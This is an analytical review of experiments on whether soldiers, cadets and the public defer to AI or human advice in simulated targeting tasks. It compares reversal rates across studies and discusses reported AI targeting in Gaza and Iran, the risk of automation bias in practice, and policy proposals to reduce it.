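However, the analysis may have missed an effect on the camera clips. The model estimates one average effect of labels within each series and does not test whether they helped more with the camera than with the rifle. Only a quarter of all clips showed the camera. If correct labels had saved the person in ten more of every hundred camera clips, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points, about as much as the difference in the clear footage. Comparing the camera clips by label would be the most useful next analysis of these data.

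### Why the labels may have had no effect

Participants were confident in what they saw, and most felt they had made the right decision, even when they were wrong or the footage was blurred. Twenty seconds was also long enough to study the person without help, and some participants found the clips slow.

Another reason, according to Dobos and colleagues, is that participants had been told the labels could be wrong. Half of the labels were wrong, and many participants said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring labels that are no better than a coin toss is the right policy, so we can infer little from it about how the same cadets would treat a system that was right 95% of the time. The team itself recommends testing a more realistic reliability, such as 80%.

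The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because people deferred to Holbrook's robot in most disagreements even though it came with a similar warning and was no more accurate. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the Australian cadets could look at the object itself and notice if the software was wrong.

After each clip, participants also said whether the labels had affected their decision. With correct labels on clear footage, 51.8% said the labels had no effect. On blurred footage, participants more often reported an effect, with 37.7% saying that correct labels had helped and 45.2% saying that wrong ones had hindered them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer from this that people rely on labels more when they see less, but the participants' decisions don't support this. Participants may have considered the labels and then made the same decision they would have made without them,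 or they may have approved of labels that agreed with them and disliked the others.

### Whether the advice mattered, and whether the machine did

The experiments answer different halves of the question, and none answers both well:

| | Did the advice change choices? | Did it matter that it came from a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli personnel | No comparison without a recommendation | Yes, they approved fewer strikes, until they got more detail |
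| Belgian cadets, aggressive or conservative AI | Yes, in morally difficult trials | No human adviser |
| Belgian cadets and officers under time pressure | No change in the attack rate, which could hide an effect | No human adviser |
| American cadets | About half moved, but no group went without advice | No clear difference, in a small sample |
| Australian cadets | No detectable effect | No human adviser |

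Only the Israeli and American studies also tested advice from a person instead of an AI. Their results differ, possibly because the Israeli study had more than 30 times as many participants. The American study was so small that it could have detected only a very large difference between the effects of human and AI advice.

The difference between the tasks may also explain it. The Israeli personnel had to trust the source about who was in the building. The American cadets could see every death toll, and the adviser added only an opinion about which deaths mattered most. People who already have the facts have less reason to ask how reliable their adviser is. If that is right, the source should matter less as people get more evidence they can check, as the Israeli researchers found when they added detail. This explanation also fits Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, in which participants could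 see the wing and tail, and the label "AI" made little difference.

Whether people take advice seems to depend more on whether they already have an answer. The Belgian cadets could be influenced when the moral choice was hard. The Australian cadets thought they could see what the person was holding, and the labels did not sway them, even when they were wrong about the camera. This is an interpretation after the fact, and the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. A better test would give the same soldiers the same strikes and vary the source of the recommendation and how much of the evidence they could inspect.

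Research on civilians suggests that people's stated views of a machine's moral advice are a poor guide to whether they follow it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. They were especially wary of utilitarian advice from an AI. Yet in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI and human advice influenced people's choices about equally in nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The American cadets showed the same mismatch. Some said they distrusted the robot's morals, but the group it advised changed its decisions as often as the group with a human adviser.

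Utilitarian advice had little effect on Wolff's participants, though deontological advice did change their decisions. By contrast, about half of the cadets changed their choice after being told to minimise total deaths. The cadets had five options, so they could follow the advice partway. One wrote that choosing to let only civilians die "would make me a monster", and took the next best option instead. With only two options, that cadet might not have changed their choice at all.

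## How far the results apply to real targeting

The experiments with military tasks disagree about how readily people follow an AI, partly because the researchers set different tasks and counted different things.

| Participants | Task | Could they check the answer? | Adviser | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 US students and 423 US adults online | Recall whether a drone target had an enemy symbol, then fire or withdraw | No, the symbol had disappeared | Robot that claimed to process such images but admitted it could err | Reversals after disagreement | 58% and 67% |
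| About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Label an aircraft friendly or enemy | Yes in the easier rounds, not always in the harder ones | Algorithm or human analyst, well tested or still in testing | Switches in all rounds with advice | 23% |
| 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public | Same aircraft task, easier rounds | Yes, against a guide | Algorithm, well tested or still in testing | Wrong advice followed, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8% for cadets, 18% for the public |
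| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject a strike | No, though some saw source data | Replica of a targeting system, or intelligence officers | Difference in approvals | Fewer approvals with the system, until participants got more detail |
| Belgian cadets | Attack or hold back with a drone | Not in the morally difficult trials | AI that leaned towards attack or towards caution | Choices with each AI and without one | Choices changed in the difficult trials |
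| 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Similar decisions in 15 or 4 seconds | Not in the morally difficult scenarios | AI | Attack rate with and without the AI | No difference found |
| 62 US cadets | Divide wartime deaths between soldiers and civilians | No, there was no right answer | Robot or human they had worked with for three months | Changes after the first advice | 49% with the robot, 48% with the human |
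| 81 Australian cadets | Shoot or spare a person on video | Yes, the object was in view | Labels that could be wrong | Correct decisions | No detectable effect |

### Which figures can be compared

The widest contrast in the table is between the drone simulation, with reversals of 58% and 67%, and the easier aircraft rounds, in which people followed wrong advice 8% or 18% of the time. But these figures are calculated differently. The drone figures count only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the aircraft figures include rounds in which the participant and the algorithm made the same mistake, and leave out every switch to right advice.

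A common measure is still possible. The random advice contradicted people in about half of the rounds, so the counts that Kahn and colleagues published for the cadets and the public imply about 796 disagreements for the young public, who switched to the algorithm's answer about 221 times. The cadets had about 258 disagreements and switched about 49 times. Together with the earlier estimates for right answers, this gives:

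| | Reversed after any disagreement | Gave up a right answer that the adviser disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation, laboratory | 58% | about 53% |
| Drone simulation, online | 67% | about 62% or 70% |
| Aircraft task, young public | about 28% | about 35% |
| Aircraft task, cadets | about 19% | about 10% |

The aircraft figures are rough because the algorithm could, by chance, have been right in somewhat more or less than half of the rounds. The 28% could be anywhere from 23% to 33%, and the 19% from 11% to 27%. On these estimates, drone participants reversed their decisions about two to three and a half times as often as aircraft participants, compared with three to eight times as often on the headline figures.

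Switching rates are less comparable than they seem, because some of the switching in the aircraft survey appears to have had little to do with the advice. The young public switched in 23% of all rounds with advice, but switched to the algorithm's answer in only about 14% of the easier rounds. Harder rounds raised switching by only about four percentage points in the full survey, too little to explain the difference. Many of the other switches probably came after the adviser had agreed with the participant. By a rough estimate, participants switched in one in seven cases of agreement, compared with one or two in a hundred in the drone simulation.

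The other results in the table cannot be converted into reversal rates. The Israeli, Belgian and Australian researchers did not compare a first answer with a second. The American cadets answered before and after advice, but each faced a single dilemma with five options, so their 48% and 49% are only loosely comparable with the drone figures. The Israeli finding of aversion concerns the difference between two sources of advice, so it does not contradict the drone result.

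### Why the drone participants gave way more often

Lack of skill does not explain why the drone participants deferred to the advice more than the young public did, because the drone participants were better at their task. They were right 65% to 72% of the time before the robot spoke, whereas the young public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right.

Participants who thought they saw a checkmark for two-thirds of a second may have felt less sure of their answers than those who matched an aircraft's wing tip to a guide. They had only a fleeting memory to go on, while the aircraft group could remember a reason for their answer. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the example of the aircraft advice screen shows only text, so the aircraft group may also have had to rely on memory when the advice appeared.

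Two experiments partly tested whether seeing less makes people defer more. In the aircraft survey, hiding one of the three features raised switching after AI advice by only 3.5 points. Blurring the footage had no detectable effect on how the Australian cadets used the labels. Unlike the drone simulation, neither experiment took the evidence away completely.

The robot in the drone task also argued aloud, while the aircraft advice was a line of text. Holbrook and colleagues tested the effect of speech within their task, and people still reversed 65.1% of the time when the machine gave its verdicts only in writing. Speech can therefore account for only a few points of the gap between the two tasks, which is at least 30 points.

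The experiments also differed in feedback. Aircraft participants learned after each of five practice rounds whether they had been right, whereas drone participants got one practice trial, in which the robot agreed with them. Feedback gave cadets, who scored 77% in practice, a reason to trust themselves, but for the public it was more of a reason to doubt themselves, since most people learned that they were wrong about half of the time. If feedback mattered much, it should have made the public more willing to take advice, yet they reversed their decisions less than half as often as the online drone participants.

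Attention may matter more than any of these. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the drone task feel serious, and kept only online participants who said they had taken it seriously. A person clicking through an aircraft survey may not read the advice at all, and so cannot defer to it. The frequent switching after the AI agreed is consistent with inattention, but equally consistent with second thoughts.

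Apart from the comparison of speech and text, no experiment has tested these explanations by varying them within one task. The aircraft task would suit such a test. Researchers could have half of the participants answer after the guide and the picture were removed, and could give only half of the participants feedback during practice. Paying people for correct final answers would help rule out inattention.

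### What real targeting adds

Even a full explanation of the gap would not show which task is more like war. Armed forces often use AI to identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, according to HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague. The person who approves a strike may therefore depend on several automated judgements at once. The experiments mostly give one person a single recommendation, and that person never sees its consequences.

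A team should be less likely than one person to defer to an AI, provided that its members check the AI's advice separately. If three reviewers would each miss half of the wrong recommendations, one in eight would get past all three when they judge independently, but half would when the second and third trust the first. In their study of accidents, Kahn and colleagues describe how several qualified officers and sailors on US Navy ships with the Aegis system help to identify a radar track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

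Training can also make people more likely to defer to a machine. Before the Patriot accidents of 2003, US Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics later faulted the training for relying on "rote drills". The missile's success in the 1991 Gulf War also made operators more confident in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and operators had the power to refuse an attack, as policies on human oversight call for, but they confirmed attacks on tracks that the system had misidentified.

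Independent sources should help people catch a machine's mistakes, but two reports based on the same intercepted phone call are not independent. A commenter on Schneier's post, who describes past work with intelligence analysts, makes a related point. When people handled information at every step, an analyst could ask where a report came from and how reliable it was. If software filters the information at several steps, the analyst may see some of the inputs without knowing what was left out. The experiments provide little evidence about this problem because they do not measure errors of omission.

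**Legal review and accountability.** A lawyer who examines a proposed strike may catch an error, and an officer who expects an investigation has a reason to check more carefully. But both safeguards could also backfire. An operator may be less careful because a lawyer will check the target later, while the lawyer may assume that the operator has verified the facts. An officer may also find it harder to explain a mistake made by overruling the system than one made by following it. The experiments with a correct answer cannot show whether these safeguards help, because participants faced almost no consequences for being wrong. The online drone participants were promised $4.50 for taking part, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

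Knowing how often a system has been right should bring people's deference closer to the level the system deserves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people use an automated aid to sort faulty goods from sound ones, and then see the true answer. In studies of this kind, people trust accurate aids more than inaccurate ones.

Officers often lack such clear feedback. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a military cannot measure accuracy properly if it assumes the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Under that rule, many mistaken strikes would count as successes, and an operator could become more confident with each one.

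Real successes can mislead people too. *The Development of Overtrust* discusses how people treat a run of good experiences as proof that something is reliable, like drivers who take their hands off the wheel because nothing has gone wrong so far. A system that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 recommendations in a row right. To rule out an error rate above 1% with similar confidence, an operator would have to know that about 300 recommendations in a row had been right.

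Real targeting can involve many decisions under time pressure, which should make people defer more to an AI because they have less time to check its advice. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment on assigning unmanned vehicles, people did miss more of the adviser's errors when deadlines were shorter. The Belgian experiment found no change in the attack rate between deadlines of 15 and 4 seconds, but it could not show whether people had followed the AI.

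None of these experiments reproduces months of similar work. The drone simulation had 12 trials, the aircraft task had 10 rounds, and the Belgian participants judged 180 scenarios. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and called for more research that follows teams over time in their real setting.

Stress usually comes with time pressure, and its effect is harder to predict. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people under stress may be quicker to trust a machine as a teammate. But the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

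The advisers in the drone and aircraft tasks were right only half of the time, which is too unreliable for any sensible army to buy. People would probably defer more to a more accurate system, and they would often be right to. In her article for Perry World House, Kahn cites US Navy pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely.

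As automation becomes more accurate, people become worse at noticing its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues report in the cadet study that Lyell and Coiera's review of research on automation bias found significantly more such errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This seriously limits how far the reassuring results apply to real targeting. The Australian cadets ignored labels that were wrong half of the time, and many stopped trusting them after the first mistake. They might have had no reason to stop trusting a system that made one mistake a month.

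More deference does not have to mean more wrongful strikes, because an accurate system gives people fewer errors to miss. With invented figures for how often operators approve wrong recommendations:

| Recommendations that are right | Wrong recommendations that operators approve | Wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 80% | 80 |
| 99% | 98% | 10 |

In the last row, the human check is nearly worthless, yet the outcome is still by far the best. But the comparison doesn't account for the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. At the error and approval rates in the last row, that system would lead to almost 180 wrong strikes a year, which is more than the total number of targets the human process finds.

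Shereshevsky is more worried about correctly identified targets than about mistaken ones. In the past, armed forces spared many lawful targets because they could not find or strike them all. If software removes that limit, destruction could grow enormously even if every target is correctly identified. An experiment on how often people reverse their answers cannot measure this harm, because it does not depend on anyone deferring to bad advice.

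Some of these differences point to more reversals in real targeting and others to fewer, and most have never been tested on decisions to kill. The figures of 58% and 67%, and 8% for cadets, show what people can do under two sets of conditions, neither of which matches an army's. They therefore don't estimate how often officers would defer to a targeting system.

### Reported use in Gaza and Iran

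Most of what is known about AI-supported targeting in war comes from journalists, and some of it is disputed. According to a passage of *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, the Israeli program Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and reports suggested that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that its commanders chose to accept. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in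 a short time. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

Even if every detail is right, these accounts describe the setting in which officers work and do not test the experiments' findings. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. That pace leaves little time for checking, though others may have checked the names already. A quick approval does not show that the operator would have decided differently without the recommendation, or that the target was wrong. To learn whether operators deferred too much, an investigator would need to know how many recommendations were mistaken and how many of those the operators rejected.

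The dispute over Lavender also concerns who is responsible. If commanders accept a known error rate and order operators to act on the output, an operator who approves in seconds is following a rule. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with one person's automation bias. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little to counter such a rule.

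### How the findings enter policy and strategy

Diplomats treated automation bias as a danger before most of this evidence existed. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States issued in February 2023, says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 provisional text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which Kahn and colleagues quote in the cadet study, calls for steps to detect automation bias and to correct or reduce it as far as possible.

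The declaration came out before researchers had published any of the results in the table, although the nine-country survey had taken place in 2022. The low error rate of the West Point cadets is compatible with the declaration's emphasis on training but doesn't prove that training works. The UN wording is harder to satisfy, because to detect automation bias an army has to know when the advice was wrong, and in combat it often won't. It could plant false targets in exercises and count how many its operators approve. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion, although a better understanding of a system's capabilities might reduce that too.

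Holbrook and colleagues propose changing the way people receive advice. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that made people think harder reduced overtrust in an AI that helped to plan healthy meals. An army could require a period of deliberation before the recommendation appears, or show the recommendation only when someone asks for it. Committing to an answer first is clearly not enough, because the drone participants had to do so before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. A longer or more demanding pause might work better.

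Shereshevsky draws a different lesson from the Israeli experiment, which found no automation bias. He wants regulators to find out when people rely on AI and when they resist it before writing rules that assume either. To address the growth in the number of targets, he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany discuss legal changes that would not depend on how well an operator resists bad advice. The law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets.

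Horowitz (2026), one of the researchers, makes the most optimistic use of the findings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. In his account, people at first overestimate a technology and stop looking for its errors. Later the technology improves, but people trust it too little because it disappointed them before. Eventually their expectations should match its performance.

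The aircraft survey only weakly supports this forecast. It compared people with different backgrounds in a single year rather than following them as they gained experience, and it is uncertain whether switching falls at all among those with the most background. In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn themselves described a less reassuring outcome, in which people regain trust in the technology as it matures and become overconfident again, though more steadily than before. That outcome fits better with Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate automation.

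Horowitz applies the argument to nuclear weapons, where experience will be especially scarce. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a computer warning of an American missile attack as a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an overconfident successor with an AI system might leave that judgement to the machine. He also notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. The officers using it would lack the same experience, so they could see it go decades without a false alarm and still not know whether to believe its first warning.
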